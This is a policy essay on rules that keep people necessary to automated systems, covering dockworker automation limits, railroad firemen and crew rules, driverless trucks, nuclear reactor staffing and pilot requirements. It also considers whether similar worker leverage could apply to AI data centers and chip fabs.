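A limit on automation needs fewer inspectors if the workers it protects can see new machines arrive and refuse to work until their employer removes the machines. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have such a limit in their contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), negotiates with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations.

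The current contract followed a three-day strike by 45,000 dockworkers in October 2024. Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025) reports that the strike drove up shipping prices and caused backlogs at about three dozen ports. The dockworkers returned to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years. The truce depended on settling the dispute over automation by January 15, according to Fortune (2025). The two sides reached a deal a week early, and nearly 99 percent of those who voted approved it, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced.

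### What the East and Gulf Coast contract forbids

USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 30, 2030, bans fully automated terminals, fully automated container-handling equipment, and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction." Hansa (2021) reports that the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found no terminal in the world that had completely automated its ship-to-shore cranes. The ban on fully automated terminals therefore covers something nobody had built by 2021. The ban on fully automated equipment matters more, because a few terminals had already automated the vehicles that carry containers between the ships and the storage yard.

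Most other new technology has to go through a procedure before the terminal operator buys it:

1. The operator writes to both sides' representatives, describing the technology and how many people would work with it.
2. It negotiates with the local union for up to 120 days.
3. If they can't agree, a committee with equal numbers from the ILA and USMX has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
4. If the committee fails, the issues go to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearings, and the ruling is binding.

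The ILA can therefore delay most new machines but not veto them. After about seven months, plus the time for hearings, an arbitrator could approve a machine with fewer workers than the union wanted.

### How many jobs must come with a new machine

Fortune (2025) reported that ports would have to hire new workers when they introduced new technology, but the contract is less definite because it sets no general ratio of jobs to machines. Its clearest staffing minimum is that each new crane that stacks containers in the yard must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The operator may work from an office but must be able to control the container's movements. When the terminal is serving only ships, staffing depends on local negotiations. The two sides also promised to develop a reliable way to count the jobs that technology creates, which they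 apparently lacked when they signed.

These terms were a retreat for the ILA, which, according to The Maritime Executive, had earlier refused even semi-automated ports. Brian Lynch, an outside observer quoted by Fortune, thought the deal would allow a little more automation.

Like other staffing rules, the minimum for yard cranes does little to stop an owner who is willing to break it and let software run the cranes during a strike. The ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes is stronger, because a conventional crane can't move without someone in its cab. An employer who wanted to replace a striking operator would have to find another skilled person and bring them to the port.

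### How the West Coast union accepted machinery

In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) on the West Coast agreed to cargo-handling machinery in return for pay and guarantees. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2023) quotes a joint statement by the union leader Harry Bridges and the port employers that the machine was "a fact of life."

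Members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) were also paid for lost work. Containers allowed other people to pack cargo away from the docks, and in November 1960 a New York arbitration board ordered employers to pay longshoremen between 35 cents and $1 for each ton in those containers, depending on how far the ship had been converted to carry containers. Employers still pay these royalties. With later royalties and related charges, the full rate is now $5.60 a ton, or $56 for a container with ten tons of cargo. The money goes toward wage supplements and healthcare for dockworkers.

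The two coasts diverged later. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), the employers won permission to use modern technology in 2002 and an explicit right to automate in 2008. In return, the association says, the ILWU's members got training, more of the maintenance and repair work, and a guarantee of 40 hours' pay a week. Two terminals, TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal, automated under the 2008 contract. CBS News counts only one other US terminal, Pier 400 in Los Angeles, where machines both stack and carry containers.

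The ILWU may have kept much of its leverage by taking over repairs. A few people in the industry told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that automated equipment can't handle unexpected situations and may need more maintenance (*Port Infrastructure*, 2024). If so, a strike by mechanics would eventually stop an automated terminal, though probably more slowly than a strike by crane operators stops a conventional one. The ILA's contract also reserves crane repairs for its members, even if employers change how the cranes are powered.

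*Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, says early adopters reported that automation had effectively eliminated disruptions from labor disputes, a benefit they had underestimated. If their experience is typical, terminal owners have a reason to automate even when the machines are no faster than people. Automation would also take away dockworkers' power to disrupt ports, which gives supporters of human leverage a reason to oppose it.

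### Whether automation improves ports

The International Transport Forum counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4 percent of the world's capacity, and found that they were "generally not more productive" than conventional ones. A port's size, location and specialization mattered more. Shipping companies and port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones, such as Rotterdam and Singapore, but this evidence does not support a general claim of this kind. Automation cut labor costs but raised capital costs, so the overall saving depended on local wages and on how many workers the machines replaced.

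The GAO's report is based mainly on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, equipment makers, unions and other organizations. Four of the ten largest US container ports used automated equipment to move cargo, compared with nine of ten large foreign ports, among them Shanghai and Qingdao. One American and one foreign operator found that their automated machines were still slower than conventional equipment after several years. A few US ports and operators thought automated equipment would take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be near the end of its life. Even so, most of the 34 thought automation could increase a terminal's capacity. The GAO also looked for published studies and performance data, but did not find enough to draw broad conclusions.

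Other findings are more favorable. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis surveyed operators of automated terminals for *Container terminal automation* and found that most of the benefits each operator expected had materialized. The operators were judging their own decisions to automate, so the survey is weak evidence about what would happen elsewhere. According to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*, a review by the research center CENIT found that automation had reduced productivity so far but could raise it in future. CENIT has done research for dockworkers' unions, whose international federation, the ITF, opposes automating terminals.

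Port automation is spreading. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76 terminals with some automation, or 9 percent of about 850 major terminals.

A ban on automation preserves jobs and leverage only where the owner would otherwise have automated, and it does so at some cost to the owner. Where automation is unprofitable, owners will keep their workers anyway, so a ban changes little. The case for restraint therefore can't depend on machines working badly. As the machines improve, a ban will protect workers more and cost owners more.

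Slowing port automation may put dockworkers at greater risk of injury. One operator told the GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal, before it automated its yard cranes, and none in the months since. However, the Forum found little solid data on whether automation makes ports safer overall.

### Two studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach

In 2022, employers and the ILWU each paid for a study of the same ports and got opposite results. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022), written for the Pacific Maritime Association, used public and previously unpublished data. It found that the automated terminals had generated more working hours and higher pay, according to AJOT's *Do automated LA and Long Beach container terminals generate more work*. An ILWU official accused Nacht and Henry of hiding job losses. SupplyChainBrain reports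 that the Economic Roundtable, a nonprofit hired by the union, concluded that two automated terminals had eliminated nearly 5 percent of roughly 13,000 jobs (at most about 650).

Both results could be true. If a terminal automates, handles 40 percent more cargo and needs 20 percent fewer hours of work per container, its workers' total hours rise by 12 percent (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). But handling the same cargo with the old equipment would have taken 25 percent more hours than that. Employers can cite the increase, while the union can cite the hours its members would otherwise have worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* notes that changes in trade may outweigh automation's effect on jobs.

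Neither result measures the workers' leverage, because a terminal could employ more people than before and keep running during a strike.

### What the contracts cost

Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, valued the new contract at about $35 billion, nearly twice the previous one, according to The Maritime Executive. If that covers all pay and benefits, it comes to about $130,000 a year for each of 45,000 workers. The top basic wage will rise from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. Most of this is what employers agreed to pay to avoid strikes and cannot be attributed to the automation rules, though the union would probably have won less if it could not stop the ports.

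Competition has already forced the ILA to make concessions. In 2015, the union and USMX cut the combined charge on cargo to and from the Caribbean and nearby countries from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents at several southern ports, because the full charge made it harder for carriers that used ILA labor to compete for that trade. An AI data-center owner that can choose between countries could demand similar concessions.

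### How a strike enforces the limit

The ILA can ask for an audit of any new technology that has gone through the procedure, and the union and USMX choose the auditor together. An operator that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers. The fine might not deter a large terminal. At $63 an hour, keeping one job filled around the clock costs about $550,000 a year in basic wages, so an operator that eliminated seven such jobs would save more than the $3.65 million it would pay in fines over a year.

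A strike would cost an operator much more. If an operator is found to have broken the automation rules and refuses to acknowledge it, the ILA may withhold its members' labor. The union may also refuse to work for any employer that defies a final ruling that the employer broke another part of the contract. But it has generally promised not to strike for new demands while the contract lasts, so its main chance to win stricter limits on automation comes when the contract expires. An operator that broke the rules in 2029 would have to negotiate with the same union in 2030.

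The strike works because nearly all container trade has to pass through ports, and cargo stops moving as soon as the crane operators walk out. The contract also covers the whole coast from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line can't avoid the union by using the next port. If a line doesn't sign, the ILA may refuse to unload its ships.

### Whether data centers and fabs could have the same limit

Workers at AI sites would have similar power only if a strike quickly stopped something valuable and owners could not move the work elsewhere.

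| | Port | Data center | Fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a strike stops | Movement of cargo | Repairs | Production of new chips |
| How soon output falls | At once | Less than half of 1 percent in three days, at the failure rates IBM and Meta reported | When machines that need people break down |
| Where owners could take the work | Ports outside the contract | Other data centers, over the network | The few other fabs that can make similar chips |

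Data-center technicians would need to strike together with the people who supply the electricity, under a contract that covered every large operator. Even then, a company could move its computing to another country much more easily than a shipping line can move New York's imports to another coast.

Fab workers have more leverage, because advanced chip making is concentrated in a few places and stopping a production line costs a great deal of money. A union of the people who repair TSMC's machines would be the nearest equivalent to the ILA, the dockworkers' union. Its strikes could slow the growth of AI, but chips already in use would keep running.

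At either kind of site, the contract would have to allow strikes over dangerous AI as well as over jobs. The ILA's no-strike promise has no exception for a danger to the public.

### Pay, public safety and buying workers out

Dockworkers have some power to protect the public. ILA members who inspect containers can take one out of service if its frame is badly damaged and might fail. The carrier can overrule them, but it owes $1,000 if the union proves that the container needed repair, or $2,000 if the violation was willful. The repairs also provide work for ILA mechanics, so the union benefits financially from careful inspections.

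If AI is dangerous, pay and safety could conflict. The ILA's strike ended with a large raise before the dispute over automation was resolved, and the ILWU gave employers the right to automate in return for guarantees. One union told the GAO that terminals automate to shift profits from workers to operators. A union with that concern might well be satisfied with a larger share of the profits. The ILA's control over jobs also has problems. The Congressional Research Service describes long-standing concerns about the hiring and pay of people with union connections in New York and New Jersey.

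An industry's owners can buy workers' consent to automation more cheaply when they need fewer workers. An AI company could afford to pay 300 data-center technicians $1 million each for permission to replace them with robots. The total would be $300 million, about 1 percent of the cost of a million H100s. Buying out all 45,000 dockworkers at the same rate would cost $45 billion.

Governments could set minimum staffing levels by law, as some do for train crews, so that unions and employers could not bargain them away. A company could still pay its technicians so well that they would never want to stop the machines.

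## Crew rules for trains and driver rules for trucks

American railroads kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, although diesel engines had made their work unnecessary. On a steam engine, the fireman loaded the fuel and looked after the boiler. The railroads and their unions argued about the job from the 1930s until the 1980s.

### How firemen stayed on diesel locomotives

In 1937 the firemen's union and most US railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement. It required a fireman on nearly every diesel locomotive, apart from light ones that moved cars around rail yards. The agreement cost the railroads very little at the time. By their own count they had 218 diesels, or one locomotive in 200, according to the *Report to the President* (1985) by Emergency Board No. 208, a panel that Ronald Reagan appointed when a strike threatened. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee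 owned no diesels at all. A staffing rule for robots might also be easiest to pass while employers own few of them.

Within about twenty years, nearly every locomotive was a diesel. The railroads tried to drop firemen from freight trains and yards in 1956, gave up, and tried again in 1959. They said outdated work rules of all kinds wasted more than $500 million a year, according to okthepk.ca's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. In Canada, after two strikes and a government inquiry, the same union had already accepted that freight and yard diesels didn't need firemen.

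President Eisenhower appointed a commission in 1960. After 96 days of hearings, it concluded in February 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. The commission wanted railroads to stop hiring firemen for freight and yard work, keep those with at least ten years' service, and pay the rest to leave, but the unions rejected the plan.

### How Congress ended the requirement

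By the summer of 1963 a national rail strike was imminent, and President Kennedy asked for unprecedented measures, according to *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. the Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In August, Congress banned the strike and sent the dispute to binding arbitration. The arbitration board allowed railroads to eliminate 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with more than ten years' service could stay until they retired, most of those with between two and ten years were entitled to a comparable job, and those with less than two years got severance pay. Over the next two years the railroads cut about 18,000 firemen and paid $36 million in separation benefits, an average of $2,000 per job.

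The firemen had little leverage of their own, because an engineer could drive a diesel without them. They relied on the threat of a strike by all the unions that ran the trains, and Congress blocked that strike when it was about to begin. Technicians who threatened to shut down a country's data centers could expect similar treatment, especially if hospitals and banks relied on them. The technicians would be in a much stronger position if the government also wanted the AI stopped.

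When the arbitration award expired in 1966, the firemen's union argued that the old rules should return. The D.C. Circuit held that the smaller crews would remain until the two sides bargained for something else, partly because reversing the cuts overnight would cause havoc. A government that suspended a staffing rule for robots, perhaps during a labor shortage, might also struggle to bring it back, because the workers would have found other jobs and nobody would have trained replacements.

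In 1972 the railroads and the United Transportation Union, which by then represented the firemen, agreed that firemen would become trainees for the engineer's job. The agreement did not require a fireman on any particular freight or yard train. About 5,000 firemen's jobs were left in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs*. Firemen's committees had just voted 46 to 43 to reject a settlement that could have ended the job. A White House panel under President Reagan recommended ending it anyway by not replacing firemen who left. The panel said the firemen's duties had disappeared by 1960 and that railroads were losing freight to trucks.

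The national requirement was therefore in full force for about 26 years, and some of the jobs it protected lasted more than 20 years after that. Technology made the firemen's main task obsolete, but eliminating their jobs took an act of Congress, severance pay and slow attrition. In 2022 the railroads' bargaining body, the NRLC, still listed an extra $6 a day for engineers working without a fireman wherever the 1950 version of the agreement would have required one.

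### State full-crew laws

Some states had written crew sizes into law. A 1907 Arkansas law required freight trains with more than 25 cars to have a crew of six: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. A 1913 law set similar minimums for crews that moved cars around yards in certain cities. Voters decisively rejected repeal in 1958. The laws also stayed in force after the 1963 arbitration, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that Congress had not intended to override the states.

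The railroads then argued that the extra workers made no real difference to safety. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in 1968. Railroad employees had described serious accidents that a fireman's lookout helped prevent. Accidents had also increased from 1964 to 1966 while railroads were cutting crews, though nobody had shown that the cuts caused the increase. Even the arbitration board had found that some yard engines needed a second person, because they had no working device to stop the train if the engineer collapsed.

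Because the evidence was so mixed, the justices held that elected lawmakers should decide how much safety was worth paying for. The laws survived because the railroads could not prove them useless. The railroads also could not show what the laws cost. They claimed $7.6 million a year in wages but admitted the true cost was lower, because smaller crews would bring other expenses, such as overtime.

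### The two-person train rule

The modern dispute is about whether a freight train needs a second crew member. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), most trains must have at least two. Kaplan Kirsch's *FRA issues final two crewmember rule* lists exceptions for some urban transit, passenger trains with approved emergency plans, and certain tourist and slow freight trains. Smaller railroads that already used one-person crews may continue if they notify the agency and adopt certain operating rules. Other railroads can apply for special approval. The online federal code of regulations (eCFR) limits these exceptions further for trains carrying hazardous materials.

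The agency had little statistical evidence for the rule. When it first proposed one in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous. It dropped that proposal in 2019. In 2024 it based its case instead on the work the second crew member does. According to Progressive Railroading, officials said railroads could lose safety functions by cutting crews to one person. They also said that if there were no rule, railroads could make those cuts without a rigorous risk assessment or even telling the agency.

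The Association of American Railroads immediately called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary," as Lassen reported in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews* (2024). The association has since pointed out that 2025 was the safest year in freight rail history on several measures. But two-person crews were still standard on the large railroads that year, so the record is weak evidence about how safe one-person crews would be.

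Railroads challenged the rule in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and accused the agency of reversing itself without good reason (Chiem, 2026, *Railroads, Feds Spar Over Train Crew Size Rule In 11th Circ*). A divided panel upheld the rule on August 11, 2026, and found the safety rationale reasonable (Chiem, 2026, *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*). In September, the industry asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

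A future administration could repeal the agency's rule, but a law would be harder to undo. In May 2026 a House committee approved a transportation bill that would require two-person crews on freight trains. President Trump endorsed the rail measure, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. The bill would also create the first federal framework for autonomous trucks, and the railroads' association called it hypocritical to do this while locking "yesterday's operating models" into law for trains.

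### California's attempts to keep a driver in the cab

In 2023, before any heavy autonomous vehicles were operating commercially in California, the state's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle over 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He called the bill unnecessary because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the authority to regulate these trucks, and he asked the state's labor agency to study the effect on jobs separately. In 2024 he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, for much the same reason. Supporters returned in 2025 with AB 33, a narrower bill on autonomous vehicles delivering commercial goods.

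After the vetoes, driverless trucks were still kept off California's roads by a separate DMV ban on autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds. The DMV lifted the ban on April 28, 2026. Companies must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that heavy trucks need 500,000 miles of testing, at least 100,000 of them in California. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* says the 500,000 miles apply to each phase of testing, which would double the total.

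The new rules give officials some control over trucks that have no driver. Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had nobody to cite. Officers in San Bruno, for example, stopped an autonomous vehicle after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go without a ticket, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Emergency officials can also order a company to move its vehicles out of an area within two minutes, which keeps a form of human veto as long as the company obeys.

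The first testing permits went to Aurora and Kodiak in August, and both companies must still use safety drivers. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to repeal the rules (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). The union says the DMV avoided a legally required study of the economic effects and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users. These details come from *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (铅笔如有神助, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

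### Driverless trucks in Texas

Aurora and Kodiak are based in California, but the state's ban led them to concentrate on Texas. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. It has since opened longer routes, including one from Fort Worth to Phoenix, according to Dnistran in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*. California's ban kept driverless trucks off its roads for years but probably did much less to slow the technology, since at least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules.

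Aurora's driverless truck business is still small. It took in $3 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $234 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that in late October the company had just over 20 new driverless trucks about to join its fleet and expected to be operating 200 by the end of the year. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reported delays with hardware and quality checks, and meeting the year-end target depended on factories reaching 20 trucks a week in early December. Aurora has said it expects 30,000 trucks by 2030.

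A federal safety rule had also hindered Aurora. When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, its driver must set up warning triangles, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. In October 2026 the federal agency that regulates trucking let companies use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The triangle rule had unintentionally required a person aboard, but a lamp could do that person's task. Lawmakers who want to keep people necessary would need to reserve tasks that are much harder to automate.

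### Why trains are easier to regulate than trucks

A railroad can't move its tracks to a state with looser rules. When Arkansas required larger crews, interstate trains stopped or slowed at the border to pick up the extra workers and drop them off. California could similarly require a driver to board trucks at the state line. That would preserve driving jobs in California, because anyone delivering there has to use its roads. But Aurora could still develop its driverless trucks in Texas, and each improvement would make California's requirement look more expensive.

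Congress could end this competition between states by requiring a driver everywhere or by stopping states from requiring one. The Supreme Court's 1966 decision suggests that lawmakers who want to override state staffing rules should say so clearly.

Trucks are also harder to regulate because one extra person adds far more to the cost of moving each container. If a worker costs $50 an hour, a second crew member on a train carrying 200 containers adds 25 cents an hour per container, while a driver on a truck carrying one container adds the full $50. Trucking companies therefore have far more reason to fight a driver requirement than railroads have to fight a requirement for a second crew member. A staffing rule for data centers would be closer to the train rule, because technicians cost little compared with chips.

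Rules for one industry can also move work to another. If trains must have two crew members and trucks need no driver, some freight will probably shift from rail to road. In 1985, Reagan's panel had a similar worry about trucks with drivers.

### When safety data favor the machine

Supporters justify most of these rules on safety grounds, although unions also want to protect jobs. The safety argument has broad public appeal, and courts have accepted it even when the evidence was thin. But opponents can defeat a rule justified this way by showing that the machine is safer without a person.

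For trucks, that will take a lot of driving. Large trucks in the US have roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a fleet averages r fatal crashes per mile, the chance that it has none in m miles is e^(−rm). This falls to 5 percent when m is about 3/r, or 200 million miles at the human rate. If a driverless fleet went that far without a fatal crash, that would be good evidence that it was safer than human drivers. California's 500,000 miles are far too few to show this, since human drivers would cover that distance without a fatal crash more than 99 percent of the time. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they would provide useful evidence sooner.

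The table assumes that each driverless truck travels 200,000 miles a year, which is possible because it doesn't need to sleep.

| Fleet | Miles per year | Time to reach 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trucks, Aurora's target for the end of 2026 | 40 million | 5 years |
| 1,000 trucks | 200 million | 1 year |
| 30,000 trucks, Aurora's expectation for 2030 | 6 billion | 12 days |

For now, the evidence is poor. The Truck Safety Coalition, which opposed the beacon exemption, complained of a "scarcity of information" about driverless trucks. States that allow large fleets will produce most of the missing data, and companies will use favorable results to challenge restrictions elsewhere. A state that keeps its ban can't prevent this and will have little evidence of its own to respond with.

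If the data do show that driverless trucks are safer, a law that keeps drivers in control for safety will lead to more deaths, and its supporters would have to defend it on other grounds. Newsom's vetoes suggest how difficult that could be, because he treated safety as a technical matter for the DMV and jobs as a separate subject for study. If the DMV judges only whether a truck is safe, it has no reason to require a driver once the truck passes.

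The firemen's history suggests that a rule can survive after experts reject the safety argument for it. Some firemen kept their jobs for more than 20 years after Eisenhower's commission called them unnecessary, because they had a strong union, protection for long-serving workers and support from voters in states like Arkansas. Supporters of human leverage could build a similar coalition, but they would do better to state their real purpose in the law from the start. A truck's safety record would then not count against the rule, because the rule's stated purpose would be to ensure that people can refuse to drive the truck.

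## Licensed operators in nuclear plants and two pilots in airliners

Nuclear plants and airliners can run for hours with nobody touching the controls, but US law still requires trained people to sit at them. Like the rules for train crews, these rules are justified on safety grounds. Regulators have relaxed them when manufacturers could show that fewer people would be as safe, and refused when manufacturers could not show this.

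### Who may run a US reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually under Part 55 of its rules. The eCFR defines an operator as someone licensed to handle a plant's controls, the mechanisms that directly change the reactor's power. Each license covers only one plant. To keep it active, operators must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can return, according to the eCFR.

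The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* bars a plant's owner from letting anyone but a licensed operator work the controls. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Workers may use other equipment that can indirectly affect the reactor's power only if that operator knows and consents, which gives the operator a veto.

Section 50.54(m) of the NRC's rules also sets a minimum crew for every shift. Senior operators, who hold a higher license, direct the others. The table shows the minimum when every reactor on the site is running.

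| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* says these numbers provide enough people to run the plant safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them." They don't cover sites with more than three reactors or control rooms that serve more than two.

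### What changed after Three Mile Island

Before 1979, a plant needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had power to open. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before someone from the next shift stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted.

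The NRC responded by requiring plants to have the larger crews by January 1984. It also wanted an engineer, called the shift technical advisor, on every shift to help operators understand unfamiliar faults.

More people would have helped little if they had all trusted the same light. Part 53, the NRC's newest set of reactor rules, requires instruments that show directly whether such valves are open or closed, according to the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*.

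### How NuScale reduced its crew

A company that wants a smaller crew has to show that the plant would be about as safe as one with the standard crew. It lists every task the crew must perform, works out which conditions would strain the crew most, and tests whether a crew of the proposed size can handle those conditions. The NRC calls this test the most important step in its review.

NuScale, an American reactor developer, designed a plant with 12 small reactors that operators would run from one control room. The NRC first accepted a crew of six licensed operators and then, in 2021, a crew of three with no shift technical advisor. It relied on the crew test, on a design that needs little action from operators, and on its staff's view that the crew would have ample time to call for help from people off shift.

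Relative to the electricity produced, NuScale's crew of three people for 12 reactors was no smaller than the old minimum of four people for one reactor. At 50 megawatts each, NuScale's reactors would produce 600 megawatts in all, or 200 for each operator. A conventional 1,000-megawatt reactor with a crew of four produces 250 megawatts for each operator.

### Part 53 and unattended microreactors

Part 53 goes further by letting companies propose their own crew if they support the proposal with analysis. It took effect on April 29, 2026, as an alternative to the older rules (American Action Forum, *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, 2026). Companies that use the older rules need an exemption to have a smaller crew, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

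The biggest change applies to what the NRC calls self-reliant plants. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes these as plants that can meet the safety criteria for accidents without human action. The NRC grants a general license to anyone at these plants whose job may involve the controls, rather than licensing each operator individually, according to the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. The owner must still train and examine these operators, and someone must monitor the reactor at all times.

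A reactor's operator may not be at the plant. The NRC's *Part 53* lists remote operation among the rule's main features. Operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. But a remote operator's command travels over a communications link, and anyone who controls that link might be able to block the command.

Part 53 also lets a plant change its output automatically in response to outside signals, as long as unsafe demands can be blocked. According to the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a licensed operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can do this. Any one of the three is enough, so the law no longer requires a person for this task.

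Microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to a few tens of megawatts, could need even fewer people. In May 2026 the NRC published a separate proposal for them, Part 57, and a presidential order requires the final version by November 23, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). To qualify, a reactor would have to hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material and expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation in an accident. Companies could request approval for fleets of identical reactors, according to POWER's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. The NRC also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026).

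Companies have a strong financial reason to want smaller crews. Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes about 20 employees, or $4 million a year if each costs $200,000. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time, this adds about 50 cents to the cost of a megawatt-hour. For a 5-megawatt reactor, it adds about $100, which could make the electricity too expensive to sell in most places.

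AI is one reason for the hurry. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the country urgently needs more power for AI, data centers and industry, according to POWER. If a data center ran on its own unattended microreactor, there would be no power-plant workers who could refuse to supply it.

The older rules may also change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026. The proposal would rewrite Part 50, which contains the table of minimum crews.

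### From three people in the cockpit to two

Section 121.385 of the federal aviation rules requires US airlines to have at least two pilots on every flight. Large airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the fuel, engines and electrical systems from a separate panel. Until the mid-1960s, federal rules required a flight engineer on planes above 80,000 pounds. After that, the requirement for new models depended on the crew's workload.

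By 1981, manufacturers had automated much of the flight engineer's job. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union, wanted three people in the cockpit of the new jets and threatened to stop flights nationwide. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded in July that two pilots could fly the new models safely and that a third person would not make them safer. The union accepted the result. Boeing, which had already started building 767s with a flight engineer's seat, converted them to two-person cockpits.

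Flight engineers kept working on older jets until airlines retired those planes, so their jobs disappeared gradually, much as the railroad firemen's did. Flying has since become far safer, which fits the task force's conclusion, although better engines, navigation and training also contributed.

### Europe's study of one pilot at the controls

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has considered whether one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, with both pilots handling takeoff and landing. These extended minimum-crew operations would let airlines send two pilots on long flights that now need three or four. EASA also looked at single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly the whole way.

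EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centers, NLR and DLR, to study whether flights with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flights with the normal two-pilot crew in present cockpits. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks. A companion study, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), covered fatigue, boredom and grogginess just after waking.

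EASA reported that equal safety with one pilot instead of two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The problems included illness, drowsiness and having no colleague to catch mistakes, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

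A rough calculation shows why illness matters so much. Suppose a pilot has a 1 percent chance of becoming incapacitated in a year, which is about one chance in 876,000 in any hour. If airlines flew 80 million hours a year with one pilot at the controls, a lone pilot would become incapacitated about 90 times a year. With two pilots who fell ill independently, both would do so in the same hour about once in 10,000 years. In reality it would happen more often, because bad food or a loss of cabin pressure can affect both pilots. A resting colleague could often take over from a lone pilot in time, but someone or something would first have to notice the problem and wake them.

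EASA has paused its work on new rules. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can monitor the pilot's health, manage workload, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. It does not expect fully single-pilot airliners in the next decade, AFM.aero reports.

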